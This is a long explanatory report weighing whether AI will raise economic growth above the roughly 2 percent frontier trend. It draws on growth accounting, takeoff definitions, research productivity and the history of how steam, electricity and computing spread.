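# Will AI speed up economic growth? The 2 percent record and the case for acceleration

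## The disagreement and the terms it uses

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. In the richest countries it has been about 2 percent a year per person for more than a century, and forecasters disagree about whether artificial intelligence will change that. In October 2025 Rob Wiblin interviewed the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said that thoughtful people's views ranged from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to growth that peaks at 1,000 percent a year or more. These people know one another's arguments but mostly have not changed their minds.

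Cotra was then a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. She attributes the disagreement to the two groups starting from different stretches of history.

Those who expect little change point to the last 100 to 150 years in the richest economies. Over that time electricity spread to every home, and the washing machine, radio, television and computer arrived, but none of them visibly raised the growth rate. Economists in this group often add that growth would have slowed below 2 percent without new technology. On this view, AI could be a major invention and still leave the growth rate unchanged.

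Those who expect rapid change look back about 10,000 years. On the estimates they use, growth in 3000 BC was perhaps 0.1 percent a year, so 2 percent is already very fast by comparison. They explain the rise by a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. If AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots, the loop would run again without waiting for human births, and there would be no particular reason for growth to stay at 2 percent. Both groups accept that the Industrial Revolution raised growth a great deal, but they disagree about whether the figures for the millennia before it are reliable.

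Each group also explains why it thinks the other is wrong. People who expect 2 percent growth to continue say that enthusiasts made the same promises for television and computers, and that any neat story about robots building robots leaves out obstacles nobody has thought of yet. People who expect rapid growth reply that their critics assume bottlenecks everywhere. They say that a particular bottleneck, when examined, may lower a peak of 1,000 percent but gives no reason for growth to stop at 2 percent, or even at 10.

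Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she leans towards rapid growth and might not give a balanced account. Still, her description helps explain why argument has changed so few minds. People who believe that detailed stories about the future nearly always predict faster change than occurs will not find a more detailed story convincing, and people who have heard "bottleneck" used as an answer to everything may dismiss a real one.

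A good deal of policy depends on this. Cotra finds that people who want to speed AI up tend to think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread without intervention, and they want to cut that to 35 years. People who fear a catastrophe tend to think AI will overturn society within a few years at most, and they want to extend that to ten. Wiblin remarked that some people in the two groups may want much the same pace but push in opposite directions because they disagree about how fast change will come without intervention.

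### Outside views and reference classes

Both groups take what forecasters call an outside view, which means predicting from how similar past cases turned out rather than from the details of the case at hand. The set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar is called the reference class.

Suppose a cook wants to know whether her new restaurant will still be open in five years. Half the new restaurants in her town close within that time, which suggests her chances are even. But this is her second restaurant, the first is thriving, and four in five second restaurants of successful owners survive. However, the last three restaurants at her address all failed within a year. These facts can all be true, so her estimated chances range from very good to dismal depending on which class of restaurants she compares hers with.

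To decide which class to use, she has to ask why restaurants fail, because counting more of them will not tell her. If the three at her address failed because nobody walks down that street, she should worry, but if their owners could not cook, she can probably ignore that record.

AI is in the same position. It is a new technology, as radio once was, and growth stayed near 2 percent through a long run of new technologies. But AI could also become a new supply of workers and inventors. In that case, a closer comparison is the long period when more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas. To choose between these classes, a forecaster needs to explain why growth held at 2 percent and why it rose before that.

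In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a long report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) began with the two trends alone. He gave more weight to the 2 percent record for the near future, because its data are more recent and of better quality, and increasing weight to the long-run record for later decades. On that basis, he would neither rule out a great acceleration by 2100 nor confidently expect one. That seems a fair place to begin, but a firmer answer depends mostly on the mechanisms by which AI could affect growth.

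### What the growth figures measure

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists adjust it for inflation before comparing years, and all the growth rates here are adjusted in this way. Because GDP values things at their price, a technology that makes something much cheaper can add little to GDP even if far more of it is produced. A reader's comment on Wiblin's post about the interview gives the example of AI-generated video, which is vastly more plentiful than it was ten years ago but adds very little to GDP because it costs so little to make.

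GDP per person is GDP divided by population, and is a rough measure of average income. Gross world product, or GWP, is the combined output of all countries. The frontier is the country or group of countries with the highest technology and GDP per person, and economists usually use the United States to represent it. They watch the frontier because growth there requires inventing new machines and methods, while a poorer country can grow quickly by adopting ones that already exist.

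Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Suppose that in one year an economy's working hours rise by 1 percent, its stock of machines and buildings rises by 3 percent, and its output rises by 3 percent. A common rule of thumb gives labour a weight of two-thirds and capital one-third. The extra inputs then account for about 1.7 points of the growth, and the remaining 1.3 points are growth in TFP. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it includes anything economists failed to measure, though they often read it as technological progress.

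Writers on this subject quote growth rates of both 2 percent and 3 percent, sometimes for the same decades. Both can be right, because the 2 percent is growth in income per person at the frontier and the 3 percent is growth in world output. Davidson explains that economists commonly split growth in world output into frontier growth per person, catch-up by poorer countries and population growth.

If output per person rises by 2 percent in every country while world population rises by 1 percent, world output grows by about 3 percent (1.02 × 1.01 ≈ 1.03). If population growth then drops to half a percent, world output can still grow by 3 percent, provided poorer countries catch up fast enough to raise the world average per person by 2.5 percent. Frontier incomes grow at 2 percent in both cases. The long-run record measures world output, while the frontier's 2 percent measures output per person,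 so population growth probably accounts for part of the gap between them.

### The arithmetic of growth rates

Small differences in a growth rate turn into large differences in output, because each year's growth builds on the last. At a yearly growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after 25 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
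| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 |
| 19% | 4 years | about 75 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |
| 100% | 1 year | about 34 million |

Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year. His "standard story", in which recent experience continues, covers everything from a marked slowdown to a rise to about 4 percent. Neither term covers growth between about 4 and 30 percent. At 10 percent, for example, world output would double about every seven years, which would surprise most economists but still fall far short of explosive growth.

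A debater in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that ten years of growth at 20 percent would expand an economy about as much as 90 years at 2 percent. Growth of 1,000 percent, the top of Wiblin's range, would multiply output elevenfold in a year. Twenty-five such years would multiply it by a 27-digit number, so the figure makes sense only as a brief peak, which is how Wiblin stated it.

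Every row of the table describes exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate stays the same from year to year. Growth is super-exponential when that rate keeps rising. For example, if output takes 35 years to double and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the second doubling takes 17.5 years and the third less than nine. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 years, which is impossible in a real economy. A super-exponential curve can therefore fit a stretch of history, even a very long one, but the economy must eventually grow more slowly than the curve predicts.

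An economy whose growth rate rises from 2 percent to a steady 4 percent accelerates once, then grows exponentially at the higher rate. Someone who expects AI to cause such a one-time increase disagrees with someone who expects a feedback loop, even if both forecast 4 percent growth for the same year.

### What people mean by slow and fast takeoff

Writers on AI often sort forecasts into slow and fast "takeoff", which loosely means the passage from AI of modest importance to AI that transforms the world. The terms cause a lot of confusion because people who argued for one or the other meant quite different things by them, so *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects the definitions.

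In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how long AI would take to go from human level to far above it. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) sets out his scale: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scale describes the ability of machines, and GDP need not follow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, expects about as fast a takeoff as anyone does, but he forecasts no period of explosive growth. He has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and he wrote in a discussion of takeoff that he expects growth to stay around 5 percent a year until everyone dies.

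In a later report published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson measured takeoff by the tasks AI can do. Takeoff runs from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* also distinguishes how quickly capabilities improve from how quickly their impact grows.

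Cotra prefers to look at physical technology. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she supposes that AI has taken over all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On a fast view, AI improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months or even days. On a slow view, the same change takes years because AI must first automate the factories and supply chains behind its own chips. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at any speed.

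The most important definition for growth forecasts comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018 he proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. To double in four years, output must grow by an average of about 19 percent a year (the fourth root of 2 is about 1.19). That is more than nine times the frontier's 2 percent and about six times the recent growth of world output. Someone who expects 2 percent growth to continue does not believe in even a slow takeoff in this sense, because output would never double within four years.

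It can also arrive with little warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays fixed at 1 and AI output starts at 1/81, total output grows by about 2 percent in the first year, 7 percent in the second, 20 percent in the third, 50 percent in the fourth and 100 percent in the fifth. Total output nearly doubles over the first four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This economy therefore just qualifies as a slow takeoff, even though its growth looks normal in the first year. The result depends heavily on the assumption of perfect replacement, and tasks that AI cannot do would change the numbers.

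More recent usage is no more consistent. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing another 80,000 Hours interview, describe a proposed "slowdown" of AI in which economic growth would still be "roughly doubling every year". This could mean that output doubles each year, which is 100 percent annual growth, or that the growth rate doubles each year, perhaps starting with a rise from 2 percent to 4 percent. Most economists would consider either one fast. The rest of this report therefore gives forecasts as growth rates.

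### Transformative AI

The phrase "transformative AI" needs similar care. Davidson reports that Cotra's older work on when such AI might arrive used it for AI that makes gross world product grow by about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. That definition is reasonable for asking when the world will change drastically, but it is no use for asking whether AI will speed up growth, because AI that left growth at 3 percent would not count as transformative.

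Here, transformative AI means AI that can do most of the work people do, at a comparable cost. The definition does not assume any particular effect on growth.

It also helps prevent a confusion that Cotra described to 80,000 Hours. In 2024 she sat on a panel whose moderator defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked whether it was more likely than not by 2030. At least seven of about ten panellists said yes. A little later, eight of them said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked how the two answers fitted together, people backed away from the definition, and some said that we more or less had such AI already. Both answers could be true, since a machine that can do every job may still cost more than the person who does it now, but the panellists did not make that argument. They had been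 picturing a much milder technology, and a forecast that such a technology will have mild effects does not conflict with the long-run record.

Definitions of AI capability differ mainly in how much physical work they include. Cotra's forecast that AI will beat the best human experts in the early 2030s covers tasks a person can do remotely from a computer. Self-sufficient AI, which she discusses in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, is a far more demanding standard. It means AI joined to mines, factories and robots that needs no human input, mental or physical. "Most of the work people do" falls between the two, since it includes a great deal of manual labour but allows for some tasks that only people can do. One of the main disagreements between the two groups is how far those remaining tasks would hold back growth.

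## The record of 2 percent growth

People who expect AI to change growth very little usually start from a chart of American GDP per person. The version in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2015), uses official US figures from 1929 onward and estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison for earlier years. Income per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars, nearly a 17-fold increase. Steady growth of 2 percent a year would have produced almost the same increase.

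On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, the line looks nearly straight. The one large dip is the Great Depression, when GDP per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, though it had passed its previous peak by 1939. Many of the other recessions are barely visible.

Growth is less steady over shorter periods. Jones compares the years before and after 1929, using peak years to keep recessions from distorting the averages, and then divides the period since 1950 into shorter spans.

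| Period | Average growth of US GDP per person, per year |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82% |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55% |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72% |

Income doubles in 28 years at 2.5 percent growth and in 41 years at 1.72 percent, so the difference matters. Average growth was steady across half-centuries, at 2.06 percent from 1900 to 1950 and 2.16 percent from 1950 to 2007, but it varied by most of a percentage point within them. If AI raised growth to 2.5 percent for six years, the period would look much like the late 1990s.

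The slowdown since the 1970s is clearer in output per hour worked. In private business, it grew 3.3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, but only 1.6 percent from 1973 to 1995. Growth recovered to nearly 3 percent between 1995 and 2007, as information technology spread, then fell to 1.7 percent from 2007 to 2013. All of the drop after 1973 came from TFP, whose contribution fell from 3.2 percentage points to less than 1. Jones's TFP figures are higher than the usual method would give, because he also attributes to TFP the growth from the extra capital it makes worthwhile. Economists still disagree about what caused the post-1973 drop. The recession explains much of the weakness after 2007, though some economists date the slowdown in TFP to 2003, before the recession began.

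GDP per person slowed less than output per hour, partly because more people had jobs. Merchants and Mechanics' *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth* (2017) points to the baby boomers and women who entered the labour force in the 1960s and 1970s, raising the hours worked per head of population.

### Is it a fact about one country?

Davidson warns that the trend is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole than in the United States. Britain is the more important comparison, because it was the frontier economy for most of the 19th century.

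In *Additive Growth*, Thomas Philippon (2022) used estimates of British income per person going back to 1600 and found almost no growth until the second half of the 17th century, slow growth after that, and faster growth from about 1830. The trend he fitted to the years after 1830 implies growth of about 1.2 percent a year at first and about 0.7 percent on the eve of the First World War. So while Britain led, the frontier grew at roughly half the 2 percent a year that people now treat as normal. Maddison's figures for Western Europe and the United States combined show growth rising from 1.24 percent a year between 1820 and 1900 to 1.94 percent between 1900 and 2006.

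After 1945, the countries that now use the euro were catching up with the United States until about 1980, but from the mid-1990s they fell behind again. Philippon measures each country's yearly gain in TFP as a share of the American level in 1947. The euro area gained 3.7 percent of that level a year up to 1990 and 1.6 percent a year afterwards. Japan's yearly gain fell from 2.9 to 1.2 percent, while that of the United States rose slightly, from 2.3 to 2.7 percent. Denmark and Sweden kept pace with the United States, so not all of Europe slowed down.

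The 150-year record of 2 percent growth is therefore a record of one country. Forecasters have good reason to study the frontier, but they chose the United States in hindsight, knowing it had stayed there. Someone who had followed the leading economy of 1850 would have found a different growth record. The United States shows that an economy can grow at a steady rate for a very long time, but its record is weaker evidence that something keeps frontier economies in general growing at 2 percent.

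### Constant percentages or constant amounts

Philippon also doubts that productivity has grown by a constant percentage even in the United States. Standard theory treats TFP growth as exponential. If the level of TFP is A, next year's gain is g × A, so the gains get larger as A rises. Philippon proposes that growth is additive, with A rising by the same amount b every year.

If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, his estimate of b, the yearly gain, is 0.0245, or growth of about 2.5 percent in the first year. Forty years later TFP has doubled, so the same gain is growth of only about 1.2 percent, and after sixty years it is about 1 percent. On this view, economists saw a slowdown in the 1970s only because they expected the gains to keep growing.

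The straight line on the chart is not enough to show that growth is exponential. When Philippon fitted an exponential curve and a quadratic one to US income per person from 1890 to 2019, both looked reasonable, although the exponential missed the final figure by about $8,000, or 13 percent. To tell exponential growth from additive growth, he fitted a model of each to TFP from 1947 to 1983 and extended them to 2019. The additive model came close to the actual figures, and the exponential one predicted far too much growth.

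He then repeated the exercise with forecasts made year by year since 1900. The exponential model's typical error was about 25 percent larger than the additive model's for forecasts ten years ahead, and more than 40 percent larger for forecasts twenty years ahead. The additive model also did better in each of the 23 countries for which he had long data series.

His tests of the trend's stability support the same conclusion. In American business, the percentage growth rate of TFP drifted down from about 2 percent in the early 1950s to about half a percent after 2010, a decline too large to be chance. The absolute amount TFP gained each year shows no drift once the gains from better education are included. A formal search for breaks in those yearly gains since 1890 finds only one, in 1933, although the data are consistent with any date from the late 1920s to the start of the Second World War.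 On a scale where TFP was 1 in 1890, the yearly gain rose at the break from 0.017 to 0.057.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) returned to the question in *Is Growth Additive?*, using data up to 2022 (Callum Jones, not Charles). They gave the additive model an initial weight of only 10 percent and adjusted it according to how well each model forecast TFP ten years ahead. The weight stayed near 10 percent until about the 1970s, then climbed close to 100 percent, where it has remained apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The result was the same for most other countries, but neither model was clearly better for China, where productivity began rising rapidly around 1980.

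Under additive TFP growth, income rises by larger and larger amounts, because better technology raises income directly and also makes it worth installing more machines. The percentage rate still falls towards zero. In Philippon's additive model, with population held constant, American GDP grows by 59 percent between 2020 and 2060, or about 1.2 percent a year, compared with a doubling in the exponential model. Someone who accepts his argument should already expect growth of less than 2 percent.

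The argument is strong for the period since the Second World War. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology and industry, describes the 20th-century evidence as compelling but the evidence for longer periods as doubtful, which seems right. Before 1914 the two models' forecasts were about equally accurate, because a slow exponential is hard to distinguish from a straight line. Philippon also had to infer British productivity from income, using assumptions about working hours that he calls heroic.

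Over the longer past, he finds that growth was additive only between breaks. The yearly gain jumped in the second half of the 17th century, around 1830 and around 1930. The new gain was 0.35 percent of the TFP level at the time of the first break, 0.82 percent at the second and 3.26 percent at the third. He links the jumps to general-purpose technologies and puts the chance of another at half a percent to 1 percent a year. In his model, the growth rate slows between breaks and jumps at each one, so the model gives no reason to rule out a jump from AI, though it suggests that such jumps are rare.

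### What kept the rate steady

Growth has stayed roughly level, but the amount of work behind each percentage point has risen enormously. If inventors had sustained that growth with constant effort, the record might well continue. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results, first for the American economy as a whole and then for particular industries and products.

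Across the economy, the effective number of researchers rose more than twentyfold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth stayed level or declined. Research productivity, meaning percentage growth per unit of research effort, halved about every 13 years. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) notes that the United States therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

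Computer chips are the best-known case. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. By the end of the period studied, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. If research had stayed as productive as it was in 1971, the growth rate of chip density would have risen 18-fold too. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, in the treatment of cancer and heart disease, and in data on individual companies. Progress in chips was among the easiest to sustain. In corn and soybeans, each percentage improvement made the next one harder by a much larger amount than in chips.

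Philippon raises a serious objection to these figures, drawing on a critique by Alexey Guzey and colleagues. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages. If progress is naturally additive, the percentage gain per researcher should fall even if researchers are achieving no less. The number of transistors that each researcher adds per year has in fact risen a great deal.

This point is fair for chips, but it doesn't hold for the economy as a whole. Even if Philippon is right that TFP has risen by the same amount each year since the 1930s, if more than twenty times as many researchers now produce that amount, each contributes less than a twentieth as much as before. Philippon accepts that additive growth does not necessarily solve this puzzle. A better reply is that nobody has measured research effort well. Callum Jones and his co-authors note that formal research spending captures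 only a fraction of innovation and that the data mostly begin after the Second World War, so it is more certain that research effort has risen than by how much.

### Where the 2 percent came from

These findings fit the theory of semi-endogenous growth, in which ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more research effort. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so income per person depends on the total number of ideas, which in turn depends on how many people look for them. The relevant researchers are those of the whole world, because countries use ideas discovered elsewhere.

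Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, used the theory to break down the 2 percent growth that the United States has averaged since the 1950s.

| Source of growth | Points per year | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Years of life that people can spend in education |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | Everyone works |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | Everyone does research |
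| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | No waste is left |
| More people, and so more researchers | 0.3 | None, while the population grows |

Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to about 13 at the end of the century, or a little under a year per decade. If an extra year raises a worker's output by around 5 percent, schooling added about half a percentage point to annual growth. But these gains have largely stopped. About 85 percent of young Americans finish high school and a third finish a four-year college, and neither share has changed much since the 1990s.

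The share of people in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent because women took jobs. This also let talented people move into work that discrimination had closed to them. One study that Jones cites found that falling barriers against women and Black Americans added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. He uses that number for the whole fourth row, though he admits that other evidence shows American manufacturers used their resources less well over time.

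The split between the third and fifth rows is the least secure. Jones attributes 1 point of growth to new ideas. He assumes that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year and that a 1 percent rise in the number of researchers eventually raises output per person by a third of a percent. A third of a point then comes from population growth, and the rest from a rising share of workers doing research. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) estimated the ratio from data. Research effort grew by 4.2 percent a year and the stock of ideas by 1.61 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.38, close to the third that Jones assumes.

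Fernald and Jones attribute more than three quarters of growth since 1950 to rising education and research intensity. An earlier paper, Jones's *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), put the figure at 80 percent. On either estimate, most of the growth that people extrapolate came from increases in education and research intensity that must eventually stop.

### A law or a balance

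The record is therefore consistent with two explanations. Something could be holding frontier growth at 2 percent and will continue to do so. Or problems may have become harder while society put more and better-educated people to work on them, about fast enough to offset the added difficulty.

Explaining steady growth as a balance makes it look like luck, since schooling, women's employment and research budgets had no reason to add up to the same total decade after decade. That coincidence is somewhat less surprising because growth was not all that steady, as the figures for shorter periods show, and because several of these factors, especially schooling, rose steadily themselves. Another weakness is that Jones's accounting begins in the 1950s, so it leaves the first eighty years of the record unexplained.

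A worse problem for the law is that economists have struggled to explain what would enforce it. Davidson reviewed the models that try and found that most produce constant growth only if some number takes exactly one value. If it is slightly higher, growth rises without limit, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades to zero. The best exception he found is a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which faster growth attracts new firms, which spread research more thinly and bring growth back down. But the model also has the number of firms growing faster than the population, while many real industries have become more concentrated. Davidson ended up about 75 percent confident that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth in incomes. Given how much research effort has risen, the balance seems more likely than the law.

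It also differs in predicting that, if the shares in Jones's table stopped rising while the labour force still grew by 1 percent a year, income per person would eventually grow by only a third of a percent a year, doubling in about two centuries. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a good deal this century, and in this theory income growth slows with it. If the number of researchers stopped rising, income growth would fall towards zero.

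When growth will slow is much less certain. Jones works through a case in which the stock of ideas grows by 2 percent a year but can sustain only 1 percent in the long run. Half of that slowdown takes 14 years if ideas get harder to find as quickly as they have across the whole economy, but 203 years if they get harder to find only as quickly as they have in chips. Fernald and Jones add that China, India and other emerging economies could keep the world's supply of researchers growing fast for another few decades. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023), a later paper for a central bankers' conference, still described the forces behind recent growth as inherently temporary.

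Davidson also cites two books that reach a similar conclusion through different arguments, Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* and Dietrich Vollrath's *Fully Grown*. Gordon argues that the great inventions of the late 19th century, such as electric light and the combustion engine, could transform daily life only once, and that ageing, stalled progress in education, inequality and public debt now hold growth back. Vollrath views the slowdown more favourably. He attributes most of it to choices people made as they grew richer. They had smaller families, which eventually leaves fewer workers per head, and they spent more of their money on services, where productivity rises slowly.

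The baby boomers raised hours worked per person when they entered the workforce, and their retirement is now reversing that boost. This slows growth, but the effect may be smaller than it seems. Merchants and Mechanics notes that American growth was strongest between 1870 and 1970, even though the typical working week became much shorter over that period.

None of this shows that growth will fall. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the same research, points out that ideas getting harder to find does not by itself imply stagnation, because effort can keep rising. But growth does not stay at 2 percent by default. On Jones's figures, an AI that added half a percentage point to annual growth would only replace what schooling used to contribute, and the chart of GDP per person would show the same straight line as before.

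## Why earlier technologies did not lift the growth rate for good

Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all spread while American income per person was rising along its nearly straight line. Economists call inventions like these general-purpose technologies, because most of the economy comes to use them. Many people think they are the best guide to AI, and reason like this:

1. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet each transformed how people work.
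2. None of them raised growth at the frontier for good.
3. Without them, growth would have fallen.
4. AI is a technology of the same kind.
5. So AI will help to keep growth near 2 percent, but will not raise it.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, made this argument bluntly to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He had looked for AI in the GDP figures, then for computers and mobile phones, and concluded that "You can't find them in GDP." He argues that technologies arrive gradually. The first iPhone had no App Store, for example, so the effect of smartphones spread over many years and blended into growth already happening. He expects the same of AI, even if it helps engineers build better AI, because search engines and code editors helped them too. When Patel asked whether growth would therefore stay at 2 percent, Karpathy said he expected the same pattern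 to continue.

He also agreed that AI continues a "hyper-exponential" trend and said the curve would become extremely vertical. Hyper-exponential means super-exponential, where the growth rate itself rises. Steady 2 percent growth is only exponential, though it also gets steeper on an ordinary chart. His forecast makes sense only if he means ordinary exponential growth.

### AI as normal technology

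The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with the same inventions, but they focus mainly on how long its effects will take. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they do not use "normal" to mean minor.

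"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider change in organisations, jobs and laws needed to use it well. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so faster invention does not necessarily make companies reorganise sooner.

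Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect gradual effects even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly, so they do not think a disappointing new model supports their view or a breakthrough undermines it. They had dismissed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now accept that it is partly correct. Households waited years for computers to become affordable, whereas a new AI feature reaches its users at once, so AI probably spreads slightly faster. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

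Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the thesis since. Their *At a glance* lists later essays that apply it to legal services and software engineering. When Mounk asked about the timescale in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected decades.

A technology that takes 40 years to spread can still raise growth above 2 percent during those years. Narayanan told Mounk that AI might matter as much as electricity or the industrial revolutions, and growth rose a great deal after the first industrial revolution.

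### What steam, electricity and computing added

The GDP curve does not show what growth would have been without computers, so looking for them in the curve, as Karpathy does, is a poor way to judge their effect. Economists instead use growth accounting. They multiply the growth of a type of machine by its share of national income, then add any productivity gains from making and using it. If steam engines earn 1 percent of national income and their total power grows by 10 percent a year, the extra engines add 0.1 percentage points to growth. Even an impressive new technology therefore adds little while it is a tiny part of the economy.

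The economic historian Nicholas Crafts applied this method to British steam power in 2004. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts found that steam added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, after more efficient high-pressure engines had spread. An IMF article (2025) describes the gains from information technology as unprecedented in speed and size when compared with steam's early effect.

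The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why electricity was slow to spread. Power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Much of this required a new factory, and owners whose old factories still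 made money had little reason to replace them quickly.

Electrification eventually brought large productivity gains. TFP growth in American manufacturing rose by about 5 percentage points in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account for roughly half of that increase.

Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated that TFP grew about 0.65 percentage points a year faster during the computing boom of the late 1990s than it had before. The title of their paper, *Raising the Speed Limit*, reflected economists' hope that the country could now grow faster indefinitely, but growth in output per hour had fallen back by the late 2000s. The economist Paul Krugman thinks people who compare AI with electricity should give equal weight to this boom, which ended disappointingly early.

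Earlier technologies did raise growth for a while, so Karpathy's version of the argument is too strong. An extra 0.65 points a year for ten years leaves output about 7 percent higher than it would have been. That is worth a great deal of money, but it is hard to see on a chart where income rises 17-fold.

### Why the rises ended

Suppose electric motors make every factory 30 percent more productive, and all the factories convert over 30 years. Their productivity grows about 0.9 percentage points a year faster while they convert. Afterwards they are still 30 percent more productive, but no factories are left to convert, so growth returns to its old rate. If another invention of the same size starts to spread just as the first one finishes, growth stays level, much as Karpathy describes.

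A technology can raise the growth rate permanently only if it keeps improving across most of the economy or makes other inventions come faster. Computers did some of both. Chips improved for decades, and laboratories everywhere used them. But Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity kept falling, so helping researchers with part of their work was evidently not enough.

Electricity's effect is less clearly temporary. American income per person grew somewhat faster after 1929 than before, and electricity is an obvious candidate to explain the jump Philippon found in yearly TFP gains around 1930. Rising education and research could also explain some of the change, so this does not prove that electricity raised growth for good. But it makes it hard to say confidently that no technology has.

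The claim that growth would otherwise have fallen is even harder to test. It is plausible if ideas are getting harder to find, but no one can observe the 20th century without computers, and some of the people who developed and installed them would have done other useful work. Krugman points out that the productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies. Many ordinary improvements can apparently sustain fast growth, so the economy may depend less on each famous invention than people who make this claim assume.

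### Why the gains came late

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured these delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. That average includes many poor countries, so it overstates the delay in the most advanced economies. They also found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

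Even after a firm buys the technology, its measured productivity may fall before it rises. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day. If it moves five of them to redesigning its work around computers, output falls to 95. The redesign is valuable, but the national accounts mostly leave it out, so productivity seems to drop by 5 percent. When the redesign is finished and the 100 workers together make 110 units a day, productivity seems to jump by 16 percent, although the firm is only 10 percent more productive than when it started.

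Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. When they counted the unmeasured investment that went with computer hardware and software, they put American TFP in 2017 about 16 percent above the official level. Weak productivity figures in the early years of AI could therefore mean either that firms are reorganising or that AI is not much use, and the figures alone do not show which.

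A technology adds more to annual growth when it spreads faster. The 30 percent improvement that added 0.9 points a year over 30 years would add 2.7 points a year if it spread in ten. If AI has the same total effect as electricity but spreads three times as quickly, it would therefore raise annual growth much more while it spreads.

### How fast AI is spreading

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on the survey question. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cites older figures showing that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. An August 2026 opinion column in Business Standard, *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, cites the latest global workforce survey by the consulting firm PwC. In that survey, 14 percent of respondents said they used generative AI every day, and 6 percent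 said the same of AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. The column does not give the survey's exact wording or date.

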